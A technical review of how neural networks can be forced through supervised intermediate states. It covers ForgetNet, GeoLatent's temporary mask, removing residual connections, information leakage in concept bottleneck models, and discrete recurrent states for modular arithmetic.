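ForgetNet can represent the correct steps of Floyd-Warshall, because the hints contain everything those steps need, but it learns them poorly. Its training loss on this task started higher than the standard design's and stayed higher, so poor generalisation to larger inputs does not fully explain its low test score.

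Bohde and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate across steps during training. At the first step, the network receives the true input and is trained to predict the true hint. At the second step, it receives its own prediction of the first hint. Early in training this prediction is mostly wrong, so the network has to learn the second step from bad input, and the errors grow with each further step. In their measurements, the gap between ForgetNet and the standard design widened at later steps. The deleted hidden state had also served as a kind of residual connection between steps. Without it, the training signal has to pass through a decoder and an encoder at each step.

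Feeding in the true hints during training would avoid the bad inputs, but the network would not learn to work from its own predictions, which are all it has at test time.

Their solution, G-ForgetNet, restores the path and then encourages the network to close it. A gate multiplies each entry of the previous hidden state by a number between 0 and 1:

```
gate_i(t) = sigmoid(MLP([x_i(t), h_i(t-1)]))
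z_i(t)    = [x_i(t), gate_i(t) * h_i(t-1)]
loss(t)   = hint loss + λ × sum over i of ||gate_i(t)||
```

MLP is a small feed-forward network, and the last term penalises an open gate. Bohde and colleagues set λ so that the penalty makes up about half of the total loss after 6,000 of the 10,000 training updates. This lets the network use the hidden state early in training, while its hints are still poor, and gives the penalty more influence later.

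The table gives the scores with the path fully open, gated, and removed. The standard design's overall score is the average of its 30 task scores.

| Task | Standard design | Gate, no penalty | G-ForgetNet | ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 48.0% | 74.3% | 97.1% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 87.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| String matching | 80.3% | 93.8% | 97.0% | 62.2% |
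| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 38.1% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 73.2% | 79.3% | 82.89% | 78.98% |

G-ForgetNet beat the standard design on all 30 tasks and beat ForgetNet on 26. Depth-first search was an exception, where each further restriction on the path helped and removing it helped most. Perhaps a network that can use the hidden state early on learns a solution that partly persists after the gate closes.

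To check whether the gate closed, Bohde and colleagues tracked the average size of the gated hidden state during training. On Floyd-Warshall, this average fell almost to zero, while the hidden state in the standard design stayed large. They saw similar declines on most other tasks. Without the penalty, the average stayed fairly constant on Floyd-Warshall and did not fall all the way to zero on another task.

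A nearly closed gate is a weaker guarantee than a missing connection. A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, and later weights can amplify a small signal, so a small hidden state may still carry information. The gate also depends on the input, so it could open on the larger test graphs. Setting the gate to exactly zero after training and measuring the scores again would test whether the model needs the path. If the scores did not drop, the path could be removed permanently.

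### What still passes between ForgetNet's steps

Even in ForgetNet, the hints probably do not restrict information to the intended step. Bohde and colleagues built on an earlier training method that uses soft hints, so the network passes on its predicted probabilities instead of a definite choice. For a list of 16 numbers, a hard pointer selects one of 16 positions and carries 4 bits. A soft pointer consists of 16 probabilities, of which 15 can vary freely. The network could use small differences among them to pass on some of what the hidden state carried before ForgetNet removed that channel. The hint loss makes this harder by pushing the probability of the correct position towards 1, but it does not control how the rest is divided among the other positions.

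The network also receives the original input again at every step. Many algorithms need this, just as the earlier example needed c after forming s, but it lets the last step work from the raw input and ignore the hints. The last step has only one round of message passing, which is not enough for many graph algorithms. It may be enough for the counting method of sorting mentioned earlier, so ForgetNet's high score on insertion sort could come from a last step that sorts the list from scratch.

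The improvement on larger inputs suggests that removing the path changed what the networks learned. This evidence is indirect, because a higher output score does not show which path the information took. A more direct test would be to replace the hints at one step and check whether the output changes to match.

### A temporary mask in GeoLatent

G-ForgetNet begins with the path open and then closes it. *GeoLatent* (Zhu, Bin and colleagues, 2026) closes a path for part of the training and then reopens it, which lets us see whether a temporary cut has a lasting effect.

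The model has 2 billion parameters and answers questions about distances, positions and directions in a photograph. Before answering, it generates three kinds of latent vectors. Two kinds have linear readouts, one for an object's position in space and one for the direction from one object to another. The third represents the scene's overall geometry and is trained to match features from a separate 3D vision network.

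Training had three stages. In the joint stage (3,311 updates), every position could attend to the image. In the bottleneck stage (1,000 updates), a mask stopped the question, the intermediate text and the answer from attending to the image, leaving only the latent positions with direct access. Because the mask also covered the text between the latents and the answer, that text could not relay information taken directly from the image. The recovery stage (3,311 updates) restored full attention. The readout losses stayed on throughout.

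With the mask in place, the model averaged 58.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 62.8% at the end of the recovery stage. The extra training may explain part of that difference. But in separate runs with 2, 4, 8 or 16 geometry vectors, the average fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points between the joint and bottleneck stages, despite the additional training. Using more vectors did not consistently reduce the drop.

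Zhu, Bin and colleagues then tested how much the answers depended on the latents at each stage. On 128 questions about direction, they stopped all later text and answer positions from reading the latents:

| End of stage | Who can see the image | Latents readable | Latents blocked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All positions | 69.53% | 68.75% | 0.78 |
| Bottleneck | Latents only | 89.06% | 25.78% | 63.28 |
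| Recovery | All positions | 82.03% | 81.25% | 0.78 |

With 128 questions, 0.78 points is a net change of one answer. The model barely depended on its latents either before or after the bottleneck stage.

The 63-point drop to the level of guessing confirms only that the mask had no significant gaps. At that stage the mask already hid the image from the text and the answer, so blocking the latents as well removed the last source of visual information. The model's 89% accuracy with the latents readable is more informative, because all the visual information behind those answers must have come through the latents.

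Blocking only the direction latents lowered accuracy on these direction questions by just 3 points. Blocking only the position latents lowered it by 36 points, and blocking only the geometry latents did not change it. The model apparently computed directions mainly from the objects' positions, although it had a supervised state for direction. The mask forced the information through the latents as a group but did not determine which of them the model used.

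Monitoring only the readouts would not have revealed these changes in use. The position readout's average error was 35, 37 and 34 centimetres in checkpoints from the three stages, while the model's dependence on the latents rose from one question in 128 to nearly all and then fell back.

To look for a lasting effect, Zhu, Bin and colleagues applied the mask again after recovery. They compared the result with a model that had skipped the bottleneck stage:

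| Model and access | SPAR-Bench | SPBench | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of bottleneck stage, image through latents only | 66.9% | 67.8% | 39.3% |
| After recovery, full attention | 73.2% | 72.1% | 43.3% |
| After recovery, image through latents only | 52.2% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| After recovery, no access to image or latents | 46.9% | 47.6% | 31.7% |
| Bottleneck stage skipped, image through latents only | 45.5% | 43.1% | 28.9% |
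| Bottleneck stage skipped, no access to image or latents | 45.5% | 43.5% | 28.9% |

The temporary cut had some lasting effect. After the recovery stage, the latents still added 5.3, 3.7 and 1.8 points to the model's scores without visual information, whereas they added nothing in the model that had skipped the bottleneck stage. But the model lost most of its ability to answer from the latents during recovery. Its SPAR-Bench score under the mask fell from 66.9% to 52.2%, compared with 46.9% without any visual information.

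The benefit for ordinary accuracy is also uncertain. The model averaged 62.8% with the bottleneck stage and 61.2% without it. But a model with an older loss for the geometry latents, no bottleneck stage, and no readout losses after the joint stage averaged 62.9%.

Anyone who wants to rely on the supervised states has to keep the mask in place when the model is in use. G-ForgetNet opens the path early in training and closes it later, which suits that aim better than GeoLatent's reverse order.

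### Training without residual connections

Masks and recurrent cuts leave the residual connections inside each layer intact. Removing those as well makes training much harder, because they give the training signal a direct route back through the network. A layer with a residual connection computes y = x + f(x), which has derivative 1 + f′(x). Without the connection, the derivative is only f′(x). If f′ is 0.5 in each of 12 layers, the signal in a network without residual connections shrinks to 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, on its way back to the first layer. With residual connections, the signal travels back along 4,096 paths, one of which skips every layer and carries it at full strength.

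Without a residual connection to preserve each position's own vector, attention's repeated averaging across positions also makes the vectors more and more alike.

*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a standard transformer with 36 blocks could not be trained without residual connections, with its loss stuck at about 7.5. A modified form of attention made training possible, but the model needed five times as many updates to match the standard design. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) found that shallower transformers, with 2, 6 and 10 layers, also had higher training error without residual connections.

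More recently, Babariya trained language models with 124 million parameters and removed the residual connection around the feed-forward part, the one around attention, or both, in all 12 blocks. Perplexity, in the last column, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Residual connections kept | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.58 | 97 |
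| Around attention only | 6.04 | 419 |
| Around the feed-forward part only | 7.57 | 1,937 |
| Neither (one run) | 7.58 | 1,966 |

The skip connection around attention matters far more than the one around the feed-forward part. Without it, keeping the feed-forward connection made almost no difference. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in experiments on image transformers. Attention failed to train without its skip connection, while performance declined only gradually without the feed-forward connection.

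The exact increase in loss is less certain. In Babariya's smaller Shakespeare models, removing only the feed-forward connection raised the loss from about 1.50 to 1.58. But in an earlier implementation the same change raised it to 3.35, as bad as removing both connections, and one attempt to reproduce the better result gave an average of 2.59 that varied widely between runs. Details such as initialisation or how the program computes attention may decide whether such a model trains at all, but Babariya did not isolate the cause. In the five matched pairs of runs at 124 million parameters, however, keeping the attention connection was always better than keeping the feed-forward connection.

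All these experiments remove connections throughout the network, but forcing information through one supervised state only requires cutting the connections that bypass it. Every other layer keeps its direct route for the training signal. ForgetNet falls in between, because it leaves the network inside each step unchanged but cuts the link between every pair of consecutive steps. This may be why it struggled at later steps, where the signal has to cross many cuts.

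*DuoJEPA* (2026) removes residual connections at only one layer of each encoder. The model has two 12-layer encoders, for example one for chest X-rays and one for the written reports on them. Each encoder has an additional "translator" layer, trained to convert its representation into the matching one in the other encoder's space. With ordinary residual connections, this layer starts out by copying its input and adding a small change. In the experiments, the network then reduced the loss by making the two encoders' representations more alike, until copying was a good enough translation. Removing both of the translator's residual connections took away the option of copying.

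The model trained with this cut, though the translator needed a special initialisation taken from Ji and colleagues, who used it to train image transformers without residual connections. Their result suggests that much of the harm from cutting everywhere comes from poor starting weights and could shrink with better ones, at least for images. These experiments had no supervised state at the cut, so they show that a network can train despite such a gap, but not that it will perform the intended step there.

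Removing a residual connection also does not limit how much information a layer can pass on. The translator's value and output weights start as orthogonal matrices, which rotate a vector without losing information. The input can no longer bypass the layer unchanged, but much of its information can still pass through the layer in another form.

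## Extra information inside a supervised state, and limits on its capacity

Suppose every bypass is closed, so a and b can reach the answer only through the supervised state. For a = 3 and b = 4, the state should hold 7, but it could hold 7.3 instead. A readout that rounds to the nearest whole number still gives the correct 7, while the decimal part encodes a = 3. The later layers can then recover b = 4 by subtraction and compute the answer as the parallel network did. Tenths work only up to a = 4, because 7.5 rounds to 8, but hundredths (7.03) can encode any digit from 0 to 9. Cutting more connections would not prevent this, because the extra information travels along the one connection that has to stay.

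A hidden vector has far more room for extra information than a single number. A linear readout with 23 outputs on a vector h of 4,096 entries computes Wh, where W is a 23 × 4,096 matrix. W has rank at most 23, so there are at least 4,096 − 23 = 4,073 independent directions v for which Wv = 0. Adding any of them to the state leaves the readout unchanged, since W(h + v) = Wh.

The step loss does not affect those directions, however accurate the readout is. Its gradient with respect to h is Wᵀ times the output error, and that product always lies within the 23 or fewer directions that W uses. The answer loss does affect the other 4,073 or more whenever information stored there helps with the answer.

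### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The first clear evidence of leakage came from image classifiers that have no bypass. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers of the form f(g(x)). The network g turns an image x, such as a knee X-ray, into one number for each of k concepts, such as whether bone spurs are present. A second network f predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those k numbers alone. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its outputs. Joint training minimises the answer loss and the concept loss together, like the combined loss at the start. All three versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

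A year later, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) traced concept predictions back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. They suspected that joint training was the cause, because it rewards g for passing on anything that helps f, and they suggested training g without the answers.

A concept's predicted probability can carry information that its label does not. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so their labels held zero bits of information. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the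 two concept probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The extra 19 points came from the exact values of the probabilities. A probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it indicates roughly where the image lies relative to the others. The output for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they varied most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The first network passed on this information, although nothing in its training encouraged it to, because a continuous output nearly always contains more information than the yes or no it stands for.

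Joint training adds an incentive to encode extra information in the supervised states, especially if the concepts omit something that the answer depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of them are true. They supervised states for only two of the facts. Knowing just those two allows at most 75% accuracy, because they agree in half the cases, which settles the answer, and in the other half the answer depends on the third fact, which has to be guessed. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two states predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model also had an unsupervised third state, the supervised states still predicted the missing fact with an AUC of almost 0.7, and the new state did not reliably represent it.

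*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model with incomplete concepts needs some leakage to be useful. Most of the field has tried to remove leakage. For example, Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the model should pass on only a definite yes or no for each concept (recounted in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025).

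### Soft states, hard states and random concepts

In a soft concept bottleneck model, the answer predictor f receives the concept probabilities. In a hard one, it receives each probability rounded to 0 or 1, which removes any extra information carried by the exact value. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests both kinds on two artificial datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. The soft model was still highly accurate, but hard concepts reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing.

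Rounding can also test a finished soft model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify pictures of fictional robots by their body parts, using concept labels from an automatic labeller. One model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when they replaced its uncertain concept values with the correct labels, which should have helped. Rounding those values to the model's own answers instead, which corrects no errors, caused a similar drop, so the models had been relying on the decimals. When the concepts were those that determined the robot's type, the models did better given the correct labels than given their own rounded answers.

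But rounding each concept does not limit what a large set of concepts can carry together. To show this, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by the side it fell on. Such "concepts" mean nothing to a person. A network then had to decide from them whether a digit (0, 1, 6 or 7) was even:

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
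|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network with access to all the pixels reached 99%.

Random words work nearly as well as relevant concepts in larger models. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used CLIP, a network that maps both images and text to vectors of 512 numbers. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the concept's description. A linear layer on the scores for 64 descriptions drawn at random from a dictionary classified photographs of ten kinds of object with 90% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a linear layer on the full image vector. With a limit of 60 concepts, random concepts gave 89.2% and two methods that choose relevant concepts gave 90.9% and 91.2%, so choosing concepts for their meaning added about two percentage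 points.

Linear algebra explains this. Let z be the image vector with d entries, and let the rows of a matrix C be the vectors for R concepts. The scores are s = Cz. If R is at least d and the rows point in random directions, C almost certainly loses nothing, and some matrix C⁺ recovers z = C⁺s. Any linear classifier on the image vector, with weights w, then has an exact copy on the concept scores:

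w · z = w · (C⁺s)

Random concepts preserve accuracy because they preserve the information in the image. Wang and Paschke prove that classes stay separable if the number of concepts is proportional to d. Far fewer were enough in their experiment, presumably because separating ten classes does not require all 512 dimensions.

Their remedy is to split the concepts among the branching points of a decision tree, so that each decision uses only a few. With 60 concepts and four branching points, accuracy was 76.5% with random words and 91.6% with relevant concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random words as the original model had in total, accuracy rose almost to that model's level, so the protection came from the small number of concepts at each decision.

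Researchers disagree about whether hard states can leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) argues that, by definition, they cannot if the concepts are also trained separately from the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues take the table above as evidence that they can. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also argues that they can, citing irrelevant concepts, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) agrees that hard states can leak.

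Much of this is a difference in definitions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines leakage as what soft concepts reveal about the answer beyond what hard ones reveal, so a hard state has none by construction. In the random-concept experiment, a correct hard value is the concept's label. If leakage means information beyond the intended steps, a set of correct hard values leaks nothing, however well it identifies the digit, and the fault lies in the choice of steps.

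Under that definition, a hard state can leak only through its errors. It might, for instance, hold 8 instead of 7 whenever a is 9. Fano's inequality limits how much this can convey. If a state has K possible values and is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the information it carries beyond the correct step is at most

H(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) bits,

where H(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For a digit with 1% errors the limit is 0.11 bits, against 3.32 bits for a whole digit. Large sets of error-prone concepts are less safe. A yes-or-no concept with 5% errors can leak up to 0.29 bits, so a hundred of them could leak up to 29 bits, which is more than enough to encode most answers.

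### Two leakage scores and their blind spots

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In *concepts-task leakage*, a state carries more information about the answer than its concept does. In *interconcept leakage*, a state carries more information about other states than the corresponding concepts carry about each other. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the state that represents it, and y for the correct answer. The two scores are

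CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

where H is entropy, and dividing by it keeps each score between 0 and 1. The overall scores are averages over concepts and pairs of concepts.

Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent coin flips and the answer is "yes" if either is true. Knowing c₁ alone removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. Now suppose the first state is 0.9 when c₁ is true, 0.4 when only c₂ is true, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding this state always gives the correct value of c₁, but its exact value alone determines the answer. Its concepts-task score is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The state also reveals c₂ whenever c₁ is false, so the interconcept score is 0.41 if the second state holds exactly c₂.

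Parisini and colleagues found soft models that behave this way. They trained two on rendered scenes of simple objects, with concept-loss weights of λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but their leakage scores differed. When they replaced all the states with the true concept values, the first model's answer accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with the accuracy lost in this replacement test, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

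A larger λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and above about 10 the models either learned the answers poorly or leaked more again. Incomplete concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A final layer too simple to compute the answer from the concepts increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons, probably because the earlier layers then had to do part of the computation and pass the result through the states. More expressive states also leaked more. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector and passes that vector on, is an extreme case. On a dataset of bird photographs, its accuracy stayed essentially the same after its designers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

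A model that ignores its concepts can still score near zero on both measures, because neither formula refers to the layers after the states. The parallel network holds exactly s in its supervised state, so the state carries as much information about the answer as s does, and the concepts-task score is zero. If the network had several such states, each exact, the interconcept score would also be zero, even though the answer would come through the bypass. Low scores are therefore evidence only against leakage, and a designer has to rule out a bypass by other means.

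The scores can also miss leakage itself. In the earlier example, where the state holds 7.03 and c is chosen at random, the answer is s × c, so once s is known, a does not help predict it. The hidden digit therefore adds no information about the answer to the state, and the concepts-task score is again zero. But the later layers can use that digit to compute the answer by the parallel route. Makonnen and colleagues measure I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the answer that the states add to the true concepts, which is also zero here. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether the states for the least relevant concepts predict the answer better than the true concepts do. This test also compares predictions of the answer, so it has the same limitation.

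The relevant quantity in this example is I(ĉ; X | c), the information that the state adds about the *input* X once the step is known. Here it is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is all the information in the hidden digit.

### Capacity in bits

A state cannot leak more information than it can hold. A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 carries at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the 40,960 bits of the hidden state mentioned earlier, about 2,700 times as much. The table gives several capacities in decimal digits, the unit used in the running example. Its last two rows assume random noise on every entry of the state, and P/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

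| State | Capacity | Whole digits it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Hard choice among 10 values | 3.32 bits | 1 |
| One token | 15 bits | 4 |
| One 16-bit number | 16 bits | 4 |
| 2,560 16-bit numbers | 40,960 bits | 12,330 |
| The same vector with noise, P/N = 1 | 1,280 bits | 385 |
| The same vector with noise, P/N = 0.01 | 18 bits | 5 |

The figures for 16-bit numbers count every possible bit pattern. A trained network will use much less of this capacity, because it cannot reliably write and read the last bit of each entry. But even a leak of a few bits can be harmful. Encoding whether a digit is odd or even takes one bit, and encoding the answer in the earlier example with c = 2 takes 2.32 bits.

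The amount of extra information a state can carry therefore depends on its spare capacity beyond the intended step. With exactly ten values for ten digits, there is no spare capacity, because representing every digit correctly uses every value. With 16 values, six are spare, so six of the digits can have two codes each. For those digits, the choice of code conveys one extra bit, which averages 0.6 bits per step across all ten digits. Twelve such steps could convey 7.2 bits, more than the 6.64 bits in the pair (a, b). The same calculation applies to the learned codebooks of vector quantization. A token that only has to represent a digit has more than 11 bits to spare.

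The noisy rows use Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise. Suppose that each of d entries has average signal power P and that the network adds independent noise of variance N. The information that gets through is at most

(d / 2) log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

At P/N = 1, each entry carries up to half a bit. Limiting 2,560 entries to the 3.32 bits of one digit would require noise power more than 500 times the signal power, and the network would have to spread the digit over all the entries to transmit it. Noise suits narrow states better, since a single entry needs P/N = 99 to carry 3.32 bits.

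Noise limits information only if something else limits the size of the signal. If training multiplies the signal by ten, P grows a hundredfold, and by the formula an entry that carried half a bit can then carry 3.33 bits.

### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

A concept loss requires each state to contain its concept and leaves it free to contain anything else. For this reason Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary concept bottleneck models have no real bottleneck. Their alternative, the *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model*, aims for

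I(Z; X | C) = 0

for each state Z with its concept C. Someone who knows the concept then learns nothing more about the input X from the state. This is the quantity that came to 3.32 bits for the state 7.03, so the condition also rules out hidden information that the leakage scores miss.

Training pursues the condition in two ways. The encoder computes a vector μ(x) and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry. Each concept value also has a fixed target point. For a yes-or-no concept the targets are 3 and −3. For a choice among several values, the target has a 3 in the position of the correct value and zeros elsewhere. A new loss term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the state's distribution and a Gaussian centred on the target. As both have the same spread, the term depends only on the distance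 between their centres:

L_min = ½ ‖μ(x) − target(C)‖²

L = L_answer + β L_step + γ L_min

Suppose the network shifts one entry up or down by 0.3 to signal something about a. The penalty is γ × ½ × 0.3² = 0.045γ. The signal is faint compared with the noise, so by Shannon's formula it can carry at most ½ log₂(1.09) ≈ 0.06 bits.

The average penalty equals I(Z; X | C) plus a remainder that is never negative, so it is an upper limit on the leakage. A penalty of 0.045 nats means the leakage is at most 0.065 bits (0.045 / ln 2). Anyone who trains such a model can compute this limit on held-out data, as long as the noise stays on.

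Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage using facts about each image that the concepts left out. They estimated the share of uncertainty about each fact that the states removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with minimal models at a low and a high γ. The first two datasets contain rendered objects, and the others contain photographs.

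| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary | Low γ | High γ | Accuracy: ordinary | Low γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

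On the rendered objects, a high γ removed the measured leakage but also most of the accuracy. A model that passes only hard concepts to its final layers was about as accurate, at 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D. The concepts alone apparently support no higher accuracy, so most of the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came from leakage. The hard model's vectors contained as much extra information before rounding (28.2% on MPI3D) as the ordinary model's, but its final layers could not use it.

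The low-γ result on Shapes3D shows that a leakage test for a few chosen facts can miss the one that matters most to the answer. Measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet accuracy was still 100%, when the concepts support about 30%. The test measured leakage of the floor and wall colours, but the task was to predict the object's shape. The states had dropped most of the colour information and kept the shape.

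On CIFAR-10 the penalty barely reduced leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy was 84.8% for both the ordinary model and the minimal model with high γ, so it would not have revealed the leakage. The penalty competes with the answer loss, which leakage still lowers whenever the concepts are incomplete. Training settles on a compromise between the two, so the model may not satisfy the condition I(Z; X | C) = 0.

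### Limits that hold for any weights

A removed connection stays closed whatever the trained weights are, but only some limits on a state's contents are as firm:

| Method | Limit on information | Does it hold for any weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer entries | Number of entries × bits per entry | Yes, but the limit is loose |
| Hard state with K values | log₂ K bits | Yes |
| Added noise | ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per entry | Only if the architecture caps the signal and the noise stays on in use |
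| Information penalty | None in advance | No |

Narrowing a vector only partly limits the extra information it can carry. Reducing the 4,096 entries of the opening example to 23, one for each output of the readout, can eliminate the directions that the readout ignores. But 23 numbers of 16 bits each can still hold 368 bits, while a choice among 23 values needs only 4.5 bits. The decimals of each entry can still carry extra information, and even a single entry could hold four digits.

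Noise can guarantee a limit on capacity if a normalisation step fixes the length of the vector, so that the network cannot get more information through by making the signal larger. The designer also has to keep the noise on after training, which can cause errors in the intended step. In the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, the noise has a fixed size, but only the penalty keeps the signal small. If every entry stayed within a power of 9, the square of the target value 3, each could carry at most 1.66 bits, but the architecture does not enforce this limit on power.

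The penalty is still the only one of these methods that acts on the *content* of the extra information. A limit of log₂ K bits applies equally to the intended step and anything else, so it removes all leakage only if the step uses the whole capacity. The penalty lets a state carry as much information as the step requires and discourages any that the step does not explain. The average penalty on held-out data gives an upper limit on the leakage for similar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, such as larger problems than those in training, μ(x) may drift away from its targets, and the designer would have to measure the limit again. A hard state with ten values carries at most 3.32 bits on those inputs too.

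## Discrete states with assigned meanings

The designer of a hard state can decide in advance what each value means, such as one value for 7 and another for 8, and train the network to choose the right one. At each step, such a network picks symbols from a fixed list, discards the vectors it used to pick them, and passes only the symbols to the next step. In the running example, the state after adding 3 and 4 would be the symbol 7. Adding 5 and 2 would produce the same symbol, so the later layers could not recover a and b from it.

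### One step of a recurrent transformer

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a network of this kind for arithmetic modulo 23. Each problem is a list of equations, such as x7 = 20, x42 = 2 and x23 = x7 + x42, and the network must find every variable's value. The equations form a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. Variables with given values have depth 1, and any other variable is one level deeper than the deepest variable it depends on. The intended algorithm computes the values one depth at a time.

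The network describes each token by four symbols, which Altabaa and colleagues call factors: its syntactic type, variable name, operation and value. The token for x23 starts with the type "variable", the name x23, no operation, and the value "empty", because the network has not computed it yet. The same transformer block then runs repeatedly, and each run is one step:

1. The block processes the vectors at all positions, using attention to move information between equations.
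2. At every position, a linear readout for each factor scores the possible symbols, and the network keeps the symbol with the highest score.
3. The network discards the processed vector.
4. It looks up a learned vector for each of the four chosen symbols and adds the four together. The sum is that position's input to the next step.

In symbols, with E for the input vectors and v for the processed ones:

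```
v_1, ..., v_n  = Block(E_1(t), ..., E_n(t))
z_i,factor     = argmax(W_factor v_i)
E_i(t+1)       = sum over factors of Embed_factor(z_i,factor)
```

At the second step, the value of x23 changes from "empty" to 22. A later equation might multiply x23 by another variable whose value is 8. The product is 176, which is 15 modulo 23, and the network can compute it only from the re-embedded symbols for 22 and 8. The readout that the loss trains also determines what the next step receives, whereas in LOTUS the readout of a latent step was not used to produce the answer.

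The loss for the values is

L_value = Σ_t Σ_{i: depth(i) ≤ t} −log p_{t,i}(correct value of i)

where p_{t,i} is the probability that the readout assigns at step t. Step 1 has targets only for the given values, step 2 also for the variables that depend directly on them, and so on. The other three factors have similar losses.

As in ForgetNet, the input stays available at every step, here through the names and operations, so a deep enough block could start again from the given values at a late step instead of using the stored ones. Altabaa and colleagues examined a two-layer version on sums of three variables and found that one step used both layers. Attention in the first layer copies the names of the three parents to the position of the unknown variable. Attention in the second layer uses those names to find the parents' values, and the feed-forward part adds them. No layer is left to fetch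 a newly computed value and calculate again, so this network probably cannot skip a depth by the same method, though a deeper block might.

### Accuracy on graphs four times larger

Altabaa and colleagues trained on graphs of up to 32 variables and tested on graphs of up to 128. They used a demanding measure, counting a graph as solved only if every value was correct. A network that gets one value in a thousand wrong, with independent errors, would solve 97% of graphs with 32 variables but only 88% of those with 128.

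A transformer that wrote out its reasoning was nearly perfect on graphs of the training size. It still did well at about 40 variables, but its accuracy fell quickly on larger graphs. A recurrent network with the same step loss but soft states, meaning that it passed its vectors on unchanged, did better and declined more slowly. Discrete states considerably improved accuracy on large graphs, and adding a form of error correction made accuracy nearly perfect at every size tested.

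The comparison between soft and discrete states is the most relevant here because the two networks share the same recurrence and supervision. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the difference to noise that builds up in the soft states until the vectors no longer resemble those from training. Re-embedding removes this noise at every step, since a slightly distorted vector for 22 still produces the symbol 22, which is then converted to its exact learned vector. It also removes any extra information the vectors held. If the soft network relied on that information, this could also have hurt it on larger graphs, and accuracy alone can't show whether the difference came from this reliance or from noise.

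Altabaa and colleagues trained the network to correct errors by randomly replacing some of the values with wrong ones, which it had to learn to recompute. This helped only when the block had four layers instead of two, presumably because the network has to check old values as well as compute new ones. The best network trained with error correction was also wider than the best one trained without it, so the two differ in size as well as training.

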